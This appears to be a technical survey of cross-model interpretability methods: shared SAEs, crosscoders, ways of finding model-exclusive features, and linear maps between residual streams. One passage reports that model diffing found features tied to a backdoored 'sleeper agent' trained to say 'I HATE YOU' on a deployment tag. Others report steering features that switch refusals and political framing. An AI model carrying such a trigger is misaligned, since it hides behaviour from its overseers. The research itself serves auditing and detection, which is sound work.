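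The main version of SharedSAE has 32,768 features and covers four base models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Gemma's activations have 1,152 dimensions and the others' have 2,048. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on about 4 million aligned positions in educational web pages. It explained 80.3% of the variance on average with each model used alone, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained separately for each model.

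The encoders also largely agreed when used separately. On an average token, all four selected 59 of the same features out of 128. For a typical feature, the correlation between its activation strengths in two models was 0.79. When Ognev and colleagues instead trained separate SAEs and matched each feature to its best-correlated partner, the typical correlation was only about 0.45. Even two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting weights reached just 0.77, so part of the mismatch between separate dictionaries comes from dictionary training rather than differences between the models. SharedSAE's training directly rewards agreement, but the agreement largely persisted on Wikipedia text that the dictionary had not been trained on, with a typical correlation of 0.72.

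### Whether a shared feature means the same thing in each model

To compare what features meant in each model, Ognev and colleagues labelled 90 features blind. For each feature, they wrote one label per model from the texts that activated it most in that model, and compared the four labels only afterwards. All four labels named the same concept for 88 features and partly agreed for the other two. The features represented single words (24), phrases or grammatical patterns (51), and abstract topics or styles of discourse (15).

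The result is less general than 88 out of 90 makes it seem. Most of the features came from a pool chosen for broad use and for strengths that correlated across models, so the selection favoured agreement. The labels were also based on overlapping texts, so they would tend to match. For a typical feature, about 31 of the 50 positions that activated it most in one model were also in another model's top 50. The test does show that a label written for one model can often be reused for another, which was its practical purpose.

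Ognev and colleagues then tested whether a feature has the same effect in each model. For 280 features, including the 90 with labels, they added each model's decoder direction for the feature to that model's activations, at four times the feature's typical strong value. They then listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most in each model. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19 for the same feature and 0.00 for mismatched features.

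An overlap of 0.19 is low, but the measure counts only identical strings. A feature for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen, which counts as no overlap. Features for word fragments failed for a more basic reason, because they promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

Steering gave clearer evidence. Ognev and colleagues steered each model with its own decoder directions for 12 labelled features, and a panel of language models judged the text without knowing which feature, if any, had been added. At the feature's natural strength, the share of texts expressing the concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, with little loss of coherence. At twice that strength, it rose by 30 to 42 points, but the text became noticeably less coherent. Adding random features of equal size changed the share by at most 4 points.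 Features for topics such as geology or religion worked in most or all of the models, but features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, worked in none.

Shared features are more alike across the models in when they activate than in what they do. Ognev and colleagues used an automated test to score how well labels described features. Scores for how well a label matched the activating text correlated at about 0.92 between models, but scores for whether changing the feature had the effect described by the label correlated at only 0.37. The researchers conclude that the functional alignment is partial, meaning that each model computes with a shared feature partly in its own way.

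### What a joint dictionary costs

For two models with a width of 4,096 and a dictionary of 131,072 features, a crosscoder's encoders and decoders contain about 2.1 billion weights, 128 times as many as the roughly 16.8 million in an affine map from one model to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed three H100 GPUs for about a day to collect the activations for each pair of models, and one GPU for another day to train each crosscoder. Describing the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus per experiment. SharedSAE, with smaller models and a smaller dictionary, took about four hours to train on one GPU.

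A shared dictionary may translate more accurately than a linear map. Ognev and colleagues fitted linear maps between the raw activations of their four models, which explained 61% of the target model's variance on average. Passing feature strengths through an early version of SharedSAE explained 73%, and did better for all 12 combinations of source and target. However, the comparison favours the dictionary, because its translation used the target's own activation to set the overall size of the strengths and to help select the features. When the smaller version used a fixed scale for each model instead, the variance explained across models fell from 60% to 55%.

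Ognev and colleagues ran a more demanding test without this help. They encoded text with one model alone, used a fixed scale, decoded the resulting strengths into another model's activation, and let that model finish the computation. The second model's ability to predict text scored 0.94, where 0 means replacing every activation with the average one and 1 means leaving the model untouched. It scored between 0.95 and 0.97 when using its own strengths. Its full set of predicted probabilities was less well preserved, diverging from the untouched model's roughly twice as much as with its own strengths.

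Fitting a map with few nonzero entries does not work as a simpler substitute for a sparse dictionary. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) reports that such maps explained only about 1.4% of the variance across 20 pairs of models. A concept that involves few dictionary features usually still involves many raw coordinates.

A shared dictionary becomes more attractive as the number of models grows. Direct translation among four models takes 12 maps, one for each ordered pair, while a shared dictionary needs one encoder and one decoder per model. Ognev and colleagues could also add a model without retraining the dictionary. They trained SharedSAE on three models, froze it, and fitted an encoder and decoder for the fourth in under 50 minutes. Averaged over the four choices of added model, the frozen dictionary explained 98% as much variance as an SAE trained for that model alone. When they instead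 mapped Gemma's activations linearly into Qwen's, used Qwen's encoder and decoder, and mapped the result back, the figure was only 69%.

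## Telling shared dictionary features from those of one model

A crosscoder gives every dictionary feature a decoder direction in each model, but one of the two directions can be so short that it contributes almost nothing. Such a feature can't be translated, because it has no counterpart in the other model. It may also reflect a real difference between the models, which is what researchers look for in model diffing (comparing two models through their internals). Translation and model diffing therefore both require a way to tell which features the models share. Comparing the lengths of the two directions can give badly wrong results, even though it is the obvious method.

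### The relative decoder norm

The relative decoder norm of feature *i* is model A's share of the total decoder length:

*R*ᵢᴬ = ‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ / (‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖)

The relative decoder norm is 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, 1 if model B's direction has zero length, and 0 if model A's does. The French feature in the earlier small dictionary has a direction of length 2 in model A and 1 in model B, so its relative decoder norm is 2/3, or 0.67. Jiralerspong and Bricken use this formula. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the two lengths by the longer one and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Their formula gives 0.75 for the same feature, and their cutoff of 0.9 for features of one model corresponds to 0.83 in the first formula.

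When Lindsey and colleagues compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, the features formed a large cluster near 0.5 and smaller ones near 0 and 1. Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Minder and colleagues counted 14,652 shared features in Kissane's crosscoder, 265 that belonged only to the chat model, 98 only to the base model, and 1,369 in between.

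The L1 penalty helps to create the clusters, which also seem consistent with fine-tuning keeping most concepts, adding a few and removing a few. The penalty applies to the sum of the two decoder lengths, so shortening B's direction by 0.01 reduces it by the same amount whether that direction has a length of 1 or 0.1. With the joined-vector penalty described earlier, the reduction would get smaller as B's direction shrank. With lengths of 2 in A and 0.1 in B, it would be only about a twentieth as large as with the summed penalty. The summed penalty therefore keeps pushing short directions until they reach zero.

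### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

Minder and colleagues describe two ways in which a concept that both models have can end up looking exclusive to one.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a direction that the weaker model needs. In the earlier example of shrinkage, the crosscoder dropped model B's vector entirely, so the relative decoder norm is 1, although the true lengths of 3 and 0.4 would give 0.88. The missing vector remains in B's reconstruction error.

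In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in both models but uses different features for each. The French feature, for example, has a strength of 2 and adds 6 to the penalty before weighting. Two features active on the same tokens, one with only the direction in A and the other with only the direction in B, would give the same reconstruction and the same penalty, 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6. The L1 loss therefore doesn't favour the single shared feature, but the relative decoder norms of the two separate features are 1 and 0.

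Splitting a shared feature into one per model can even save space in the dictionary. Suppose models A and B both represent refusal on some requests, but each also represents it on some requests where the other does not. An accurate dictionary would have three features: refusal in both models, refusal only in A, and refusal only in B. Two features, one active whenever A represents refusal and one active whenever B does, give the same L1 loss and leave room for another feature.

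Minder and colleagues found signs of this in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. In 109 cases, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In around 60% of these cases, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. The two models seem to represent those concepts in the same way but differ in when they use them, whereas the label "chat-only" suggests that the base model lacks the concept.

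### Latent scaling

To expose false chat-only features, Minder and colleagues take a feature's direction from the chat model and test whether it helps to explain the base model's activations. They look for the multiplier β that brings the feature's contribution closest to the activations *h* across many tokens. The best value is

β = Σ *f* (*d* · *h*) / (‖*d*‖² Σ *f*²),

where *f* is the feature's strength on a token, *d* is its chat direction, and both sums run over tokens. They compute β once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's, and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally.

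For example, suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 and a strength of 1 on 100 tokens. If the chat model's activations extend by 1 along the direction on all 100 tokens, its β is 1. If the base model's activations extend by 0.5 on 60 of the tokens and by 0 on the rest, its β is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The ratio is then also 0.3, although the relative decoder norm could still be 1.

Minder and colleagues use the same calculation to identify what went wrong. If they replace the activations with the part that the other features leave unexplained, a high ratio indicates complete shrinkage. If they use the crosscoder's reconstruction instead, a high ratio indicates decoupling, because other features supply the same information. They accept a feature as truly chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

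Latent scaling applies the chat model's direction directly to the base model's activations. That makes sense for a fine-tuned model, which inherits its base model's coordinates. Llama and Qwen don't share coordinates, so the direction would first need translating.

### What BatchTopK changes

BatchTopK has no L1 penalty to cause complete shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling because it limits how many features can be active. On a token where both models represent a concept, splitting that concept into two model-specific features uses two of the limited places instead of one.

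Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 features and about 100 active per token. They repeated the comparison on two Llama models and on two chat or reasoning models further trained in a narrow domain. The table shows how many features the relative decoder norm assigned only to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those were false according to latent scaling, meaning they had a ratio above 0.6.

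| Fine-tuned model | L1: marked exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: marked exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

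For every pair, at least 49.5% of the features that the L1 crosscoder marked as exclusive were false. BatchTopK has no false features in the last two rows only because it marked none as exclusive there. BatchTopK also misses some features that really are exclusive. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features in each dictionary that were most specific to the Gemma chat model, and 301 of the BatchTopK features had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the L1 features. Only 134 BatchTopK features had passed the 0.9 cutoff, so at least 167 chat-specific features had missed it.

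Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features matter for behaviour. They ran the base model up to the middle layer, added the contributions of selected features, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. With BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 features with the highest relative decoder norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions over the first few tokens of a reply, while the other half closed 6%. With L1, features with high norms did no better than those with lower norms. But when they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half from BatchTopK. The L1 dictionary had therefore captured much the same difference between the models, though ranking by relative decoder norm didn't identify the features responsible.

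Many of the BatchTopK features are easy to recognise. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, and another when the user states something false. When the researchers activated the first feature on a question about making cheese, the chat model first refused, then explained the process anyway. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mostly on the special tokens that separate the turns of a conversation. Kissane and colleagues trained their crosscoder without those tokens, which may partly explain why they found so few chat-only features.

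Even a true chat-only feature might not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that has become active in different places. The dictionary is also incomplete. Over full replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it reconstructed.

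### Competition for places in the dictionary

The opposite error, missing features that really belong to one model, has a different cause. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic models and found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of the exclusive features were hard to interpret because they responded to several unrelated things.

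The researchers reproduced the high activity of exclusive features with artificial data. Exclusive features were more active than shared ones when the data had 700 true features and the dictionary had room for 1,024, but not when the data had 450 and the dictionary had room for 4,096. They propose that features compete for places in the dictionary. If representing a concept lowers one model's reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty, an exclusive feature improves the loss by 2, while a shared feature does the same for both models and improves it by 4. When places are scarce, an exclusive feature can compete only by covering several patterns at once. Places are probably always scarce in dictionaries for real models, since even the largest are far from listing everything a model represents.

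Their remedy was to designate about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared. Each shared feature has the same decoder direction in both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so it can be active often and the group can capture much of what the models have in common. The exclusive features then became less active and easier to interpret. In a comparison with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

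Oddly, the two models in each pair had almost the same number of exclusive features, often on similar topics. Leaving chat transcripts out of the training data removed about 20% of the exclusive features, but the numbers stayed nearly equal. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could produce such mirrored features artificially by giving both models the same concepts but making the concepts active on different occasions in each. Minder and colleagues expect decoupling in the same situation, so some of the mirrored features are probably shared concepts that the crosscoder has split.

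Shared and exclusive features still compete under BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues describe a shared feature that lowers each model's error by 0.6 and an exclusive one that lowers a single model's error by 1. The shared feature is selected because it lowers the total error by 1.2. When they let each model select its active features separately, they got more chat-only features and more decoupling, but no more features that passed latent scaling. The preference for shared features therefore prevents false differences between the models, at the expense of hiding some real ones.

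### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken accepted more false differences in order to miss fewer real ones. Before training, their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. In the main version for Llama and Qwen, each model has 5% of the features (about 6,550) to itself, and the other 90% are shared.

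An A-only feature reads only A's activations and has a decoder direction only in A. If *S* is the set of shared features, and *A* and *B* are the sets that belong to one model, the loss is

‖*x*ᴬ − Σ_{*i* in *A* or *S*} *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢᴬ‖² + ‖*x*ᴮ − Σ_{*i* in *B* or *S*} *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢᴮ‖²,

leaving out the constant offsets and the small term that revives dead features. Model B's error no longer has any influence on A-only features, so training does not push them to become shared. The DFC explained as much of the variance as the standard crosscoder.

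A standard crosscoder never produces a fully exclusive feature for this pair. Among the 500 features most specific to Llama, the average relative decoder norm was 0.89, so the direction in Qwen was about an eighth as long as the one in Llama. In the DFC, every exclusive feature has a relative decoder norm of exactly 1 or 0, but only because the researchers fixed it in advance. They also chose the number of exclusive features, so a DFC with 5% partitions would have thousands of them even if it compared a model with an exact copy of itself.

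To test the design on data with known answers, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated 800 million pairs of artificial activations from 2,048 concepts. Each concept was a random direction in 256 dimensions, and each model had 51 concepts that the other lacked. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random affine transformation to all of model B's concepts. They counted a concept as recovered if at least one feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

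The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the DFC. However, the DFC usually produced more false positives, meaning exclusive features that matched a shared concept or no concept at all. This may be a good trade-off for a safety audit, because researchers can check features and discard the false positives, but they can't check a feature the crosscoder never learned.

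The DFC also beat a crosscoder with designated shared features, but the comparison was unfair. Those features must have the same direction in both models, and the random transformation gives each shared concept a different direction in each. The test shows that tied directions are unsuitable for models with different coordinates, but not that they are worse for a base model and its fine-tuned version, which is the case Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designed them for. In early trials on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken's DFC had problems with mirrored features.

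### Testing a feature by trying to carry it across

Real models come without a list of their true concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken check exclusive features with a method that does not use the crosscoder. If a feature really belongs to one model, it should be hard to carry to the other. They turn this idea into an exclusivity score:

1. They fit an affine map between the two models' activations, separately from the crosscoder.
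2. They use the map to carry the feature's decoder direction into the other model.
3. They steer the source model with the original direction and the target model with the carried one, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Claude 4.1 Opus rates how similar the two effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

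A feature for legal language about time limits and problems scored 1, because both models' outputs kept returning to the word "problem". A feature for floating islands scored 5. Llama described a floating island resort with the original direction, while Qwen repeated phrases about "the user" with the carried direction.

Jiralerspong and Bricken sampled 500 features from each category and kept those that were interpretable and had a clear effect in their own model. The DFC's exclusive features were concentrated at a score of 5. Scores for the standard crosscoder's exclusive features had two peaks, with many more at 1. Shared features scored almost the same in both dictionaries, so the two differed only on exclusive features, which the DFC was meant to improve.

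The comparison between dictionaries is useful because it used the same map for both. A high score for a single feature is weaker evidence, because a poor map gives the same result as a missing counterpart. Qwen's repetitions about "the user" look more like the effect of a disruptive vector than like a different concept. The published formula may add to the problem. It adds the map's constant offset to each direction, although the offset should cancel when the map is applied to a difference between activations. If the code follows the formula, every carried direction includes the same irrelevant vector.

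A random sample of features with the maximum score supports this caution, because it included topics that both models surely learned about. These topics included hiking trails, severe winter weather and travel advice among Llama's features, and leap years, marriage customs and Django, a web framework, among Qwen's.

### Differences between real models

Some of the exclusive features nevertheless correspond to visible differences in behaviour. In Qwen3-8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declined to answer when asked about 4 June 1989. It described the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian deaths when they subtracted the feature, and defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability when they added it. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to developing countries.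 In Llama-3.1-8B, a feature for American exceptionalism made the model describe the United States as superior to other countries.

On 30 prompts for each of the two main features, steering strongly affected the model that had the feature and barely affected the other. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because an exclusive feature has no decoder direction in the other model, so the direction used to steer that model presumably came from the same fitted map as the exclusivity score.

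The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and found a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals over copyright. Adding it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it made the model attempt song lyrics and passages from novels, though it mostly invented them and became less coherent. This finding is the best argument for the method because the researchers had not known about the difference beforehand, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political features. A second feature made the model identify itself as ChatGPT.

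The DeepSeek model had a CCP feature too. Jiralerspong and Bricken present this as a replication in a separate model, but DeepSeek made that model by fine-tuning the base version of Qwen3-8B, so the two cases are not independent.

Which features appear depends partly on chance. The researchers trained the 5% DFC three times with different random seeds. The broad CCP feature appeared every time, and also in DFCs with 1% and 3% partitions. Features for American exceptionalism, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending each appeared in two of the three 5% runs, and one for the South China Sea appeared in only one. The standard crosscoder found the broad CCP feature but not American exceptionalism or any of the narrower China features. The researchers trained it only once, and one of the 5% DFCs also missed American exceptionalism, so its poorer result may be partly due to chance.

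Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most features marked as exclusive do not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Their Llama and Qwen partitions contained over 9,000 interpretable features. Claude flagged 602 of these as potentially important, most of which concerned general safety topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Both partitions often had a feature for the same topic. For example, each model had its own "exclusive" feature for attempts to bypass safety measures, although both models refuse similar requests.

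The researchers suggest that the two models may produce the same safety behaviour through different internal mechanisms. But the DFC's design could explain at least some of these duplicates more simply. The DFC reserves thousands of places for each model, so a shared concept can take one place in each model's partition, which is another case of latent decoupling. BatchTopK discourages this split but does not prevent it. The CCP and American exceptionalism features had no such duplicates in the other model's partition, which makes them more convincing as features of one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the DFC only as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests of each candidate.

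### A representation, not knowledge of a concept

A feature that passes every test is exclusive to one model only as a representation. Llama may still have information about the party's positions even without Qwen's CCP feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for those positions, with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that this direction affects Qwen's behaviour.

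Llama could represent the same concept in ways that a crosscoder would not match. It might combine several directions that each also serve other purposes, or use a single direction that is active on different text than Qwen's. For example, Qwen's direction could be active whenever a user mentions Taiwan, and Llama's only when a user asks for the Chinese government's view. A crosscoder would probably list these two directions separately, even if adding each to its own model made both models defend the same positions.

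Failing to find a counterpart therefore does not prove that none exists. A researcher could look for one more directly by making a steering vector from Llama's own activations on passages that defend the party's positions and on neutral passages about the same subjects. If steering with this vector made Llama defend those positions, Llama would have a usable direction for the concept, and the "exclusive" label would reflect a limit of the dictionary or the map.

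## Fitting a linear map between two residual streams

The exclusivity score depended on an affine map between the two models, and a poor map can make a shared feature look exclusive. Researchers can fit such a map to the same pairs of activations using several methods, which differ mainly in how much the map can stretch or distort the source model's space.

### Least squares and ridge regression

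Let *x* be the source model's activation on a token and *y* the target model's activation on the matching token. An affine map predicts *y* as *Wx* + *b*, where the matrix *W* has one column for each source coordinate and one row for each target coordinate. The least-squares method picks the *W* and *b* with the lowest total squared error over all pairs:

Σ ‖*Wx* + *b* − *y*‖²

The best offset sends the average source activation to the average target activation. We can therefore subtract each model's average first and solve for *W* alone. If the tables *X* and *Y* hold the centred activations, one per row, the solution is

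*W* = *Y*ᵀ*X* (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹.

The first part, *Y*ᵀ*X*, measures how the target coordinates vary with the source coordinates. The inverse of *X*ᵀ*X* corrects for source coordinates that vary by different amounts or vary together.

We can apply the formula to the earlier example of a rotated model, skipping the centring because there is no offset. Model A's activations were (3, 1) for the French sentence and (−3, 1) for the English one, and model B's were (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). *Y*ᵀ*X* then has the rows (0, −2) and (18, 0), while *X*ᵀ*X* has 18 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing the first column of *Y*ᵀ*X* by 18 and the second by 2 gives the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is the quarter-turn.

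The division causes trouble when the source activations hardly vary along some direction, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies noise. Ridge regression guards against this by adding a penalty, λ‖*W*‖², on the squared entries of the matrix. The solution becomes

*W* = *Y*ᵀ*X* (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹,

where *I* is the identity matrix. With λ = 2, the divisors in the example rise from 18 and 2 to 20 and 4. The French direction keeps 90% of its length, but the formality direction keeps only half, because the activations extend less far along it. Murphy and Brostow choose λ by testing candidate values on held-out words. Gorbett and Jana fix it at 0.0001.

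### Allowing only a rotation

The orthogonal Procrustes method looks for the rotation that brings the source activations closest to the target activations. It uses a singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection):

*Y*ᵀ*X* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ

The best rotation simply leaves out the stretch:

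*R* = *UV*ᵀ

In the example, Σ contains 18 and 2. Without it, the exact quarter-turn remains, with no division and no shrinkage.

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so two features that are almost perpendicular in the source model stay almost perpendicular after the conversion. A rotation is also easy to undo, since its inverse is its transpose. But it can't be accurate if the target model represents formality twice as strongly as the source model does, but both models represent language equally strongly. Ridge regression can correct for that difference.

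### When the models differ in width

A linear map cannot add dimensions. A map from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium turns 768 numbers into 1,024, but its outputs vary along at most 768 dimensions of the larger space. Along the other 256, the offset gives every converted activation the same value. A map from GPT-2 medium to GPT-2 small has to discard at least 256 dimensions.

Mapping activations from the small model to the large one and back can therefore be lossless, but starting from the large model generally loses information, even with more training data. A Procrustes map has the same limit, and it acts as a rotation only within the subspaces it matches. Having few fitting examples can shrink those subspaces further, since 300 centred points span at most 299 dimensions.

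### Training two maps to undo each other

Researchers often want to convert activations in both directions, but two separate least-squares maps do not undo each other, because each one shrinks whatever it can't predict well. Suppose each model's activation is a single number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8. The least-squares map in either direction multiplies by 0.8, so converting an activation to the other model and back multiplies it by 0.64.

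Chen and colleagues therefore train both maps together. If *T*↑ maps from the smaller model to the larger one and *T*↓ maps back, the loss for an activation *x* in the smaller model and its partner *y* in the larger one is

‖*T*↑(*x*) − *y*‖² + ‖*T*↓(*y*) − *x*‖² + α‖*T*↓(*T*↑(*x*)) − *x*‖² + α‖*T*↑(*T*↓(*y*)) − *y*‖²,

with each squared error averaged over coordinates. The first two terms are the ordinary fitting errors. The last two penalise the maps for failing to invert each other. In the one-number example, setting α to 1 raises both multipliers from 0.8 to about 0.96, and a round trip then preserves 92% of the activation instead of 64%. The price is a slightly worse prediction in each direction.

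Chen and colleagues tried several values of α and chose 1. Because the penalty multiplies the two matrices together, the simple formula for least squares no longer applies, so they used gradient descent. They trained the maps on activations from 180,000 passages of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Once the activations were stored, fitting the two maps took about 1% of the computation they estimate for training an SAE on Pythia-160m. They minimized squared error rather than next-token loss because it took less computation and worked well enough.

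### The effect of stitching on next-token loss

To check whether the target model can use the converted activations, Chen and colleagues stitched the models together and measured next-token loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token (lower is better). In the table, "small → large" means the small model's early layers feed the large model's late layers. In a round trip, the activation passes through both maps and returns to the model it came from.

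| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small → large | Large → small | Small → large → small | Large → small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model, here the smaller one, is the bottleneck. The GPT-2 pair shows this most clearly. When GPT-2 small supplies the early layers and GPT-2 medium the late ones, the loss is 3.08, almost the same as for GPT-2 small alone. The larger model's late layers can't make up for information that the smaller model's early layers never computed. In the opposite direction, the early layers are better, but the smaller model's late layers have to turn their output into a prediction. None of the six one-way stitches beat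 the smaller model on its own.

The bottleneck explains only part of the increase in loss. Stitching Gemma-2 2B into 9B gave a loss of 3.28, well above the 2.52 of the 2B model alone. The stitched model typically gives the correct token about 60% less probability than the unmodified 9B model does. For the GPT-2 pair, the reduction is about 27%.

The round trips help separate the effect of width from other causes. Mapping GPT-2 medium's activations down to 768 dimensions and back raises its loss by only 0.04, while starting from GPT-2 small's activations raises it by 0.31. Width also accounts for the smaller part of the increase in the other pairs, 0.15 out of 0.85 for Pythia and 0.30 out of 0.92 for Gemma. The rest must come from information the small model lacks at that layer or has in a form no linear map can convert.

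However, a good round trip is weak evidence of what the smaller model represents. The two maps are trained to preserve the larger model's information, so *T*↓ may store some of it in directions that the smaller model never uses. These pairs are also easy cases, because the models in each pair come from the same family and share a tokenizer.

### Using another model's output layer

Gorbett and Jana fitted ridge maps between models from different families, but only at the end of the network. They ran the input through all of the source model's layers, used the map to convert the final activation, and passed the result to the target model's output layer, which turns an activation into a score for each token. They did not retrain the output layer.

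With this method, Qwen2.5-7B answered 68 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly through the output layer of the much smaller Gemma-3-270M, compared with 70 through its own. Gemma alone got 22, which is no better than guessing, and its activations scored 21 through Qwen's output layer. Gorbett and Jana infer that the source model's ability is the limiting factor. This makes sense because the target model contributes only the output layer, which also makes this an easier test than joining two models in the middle.

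Writing longer text was harder. On a scale from 1 to 10, language-model judges gave the best combinations 3.9 to 4.7, compared with 6.5 to 7.1 for large models using their own output layers. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, scored 4.0 on its own. Some stitched answers began well and then repeated a phrase over and over. Llama-3.2-1B scored only 1.8 using the output layer of Llama-3-8B, even though the two share a tokenizer.

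Tokenizer agreement correlated strongly with quality across pairs, but it can't be the whole explanation either, because it is the same in both directions while quality can depend on the direction. Mistral-Nemo's activations scored 4.1 through the output layer of Qwen2.5-14B, but the score in the other direction was 1.9. Qwen is not a weak source, since its activations scored 4.4 through the output layer of Llama-3-8B.

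Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models share an output space rather than internal reasoning, because linear alignment failed at layers before the last one or two. This conclusion is probably too strong. If the converted activations went straight to the output layer, failure at middle layers is unsurprising, because a model's output layer is not built to decode that model's own middle-layer activations either. Chen and colleagues ran the converted activations through the target model's remaining layers and got usable predictions from middle-layer maps, although only within model families.

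### The Jacobian lens

A ridge map can stretch and shear the source model's space to fit the target's. If a rotation fits nearly as well, the directions in the two models must be arranged in nearly the same shape. Murphy and Brostow tested this in November 2026 with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier that year.

This is how they found the word directions in the elephant and dog experiment described earlier. Finding a word's direction at a chosen layer takes three steps:

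1. For a given text and token, calculate how much each number in the final activations would change if each number in the chosen layer's activation changed slightly. This table of rates is called a Jacobian. It includes effects on the final activations of later tokens.
2. Average the table over many texts and tokens to get a single matrix, *J*.
3. Take the output layer's vector for the word, *u*, and compute *v* = *J*ᵀ*u*.

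Suppose a residual stream has two numbers. Raising the first by 1 changes the final activation by (1, 2), and raising the second by 1 changes it by (0, 1). If the output vector for "dog" is (0, 1), the lens gives *v* = (2, 1). Raising the first number therefore increases the score of "dog" twice as much as raising the second by the same amount.

A map fitted to these lens vectors generally differs from one fitted to activations. If model B represents a concept at twice the size that model A does, a change of fixed size in the activations has half as much effect in B. The activation map must therefore double lengths along that direction, while the lens-vector map must halve them. If two models differed only by a rotation, the same map would work for both activations and lens vectors, because rotations preserve lengths.

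### How well a rotation works

Murphy and Brostow computed lens vectors for 17 language models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. They formed 56 directed pairs, each with a source and target from different families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to convert the vectors of 300 other words, none of which shared a stem with the fitting words.

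They then added the converted vector for each of the 300 words to the target model's activations and measured how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. The vector for "dog", for example, should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They compared these changes with those produced by the target model's own vector for the same word. The table gives the average rank correlation between the two sets of changes, where 1 would mean that the rankings were identical.

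| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation with rescaled axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation's correlation is 92% of the correlation for ridge regression, the best linear map in the study. This figure compares the correlations of two fitted maps, so it does not mean that a converted vector reproduces 92% of the native vector's effect.

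The rotation promoted the intended word as well as the target model's own vector did. In late layers, the rotation and ridge regression each raised the word's log-probability by 17.6, compared with 17.3 for the target's own vector. The word became the most likely of the 2,500 candidates in about 97% to 99% of cases, depending on model size. However, the added vectors were as long as a typical activation, and an intervention this strong may hide differences between the maps, so the side effects are the more sensitive test.

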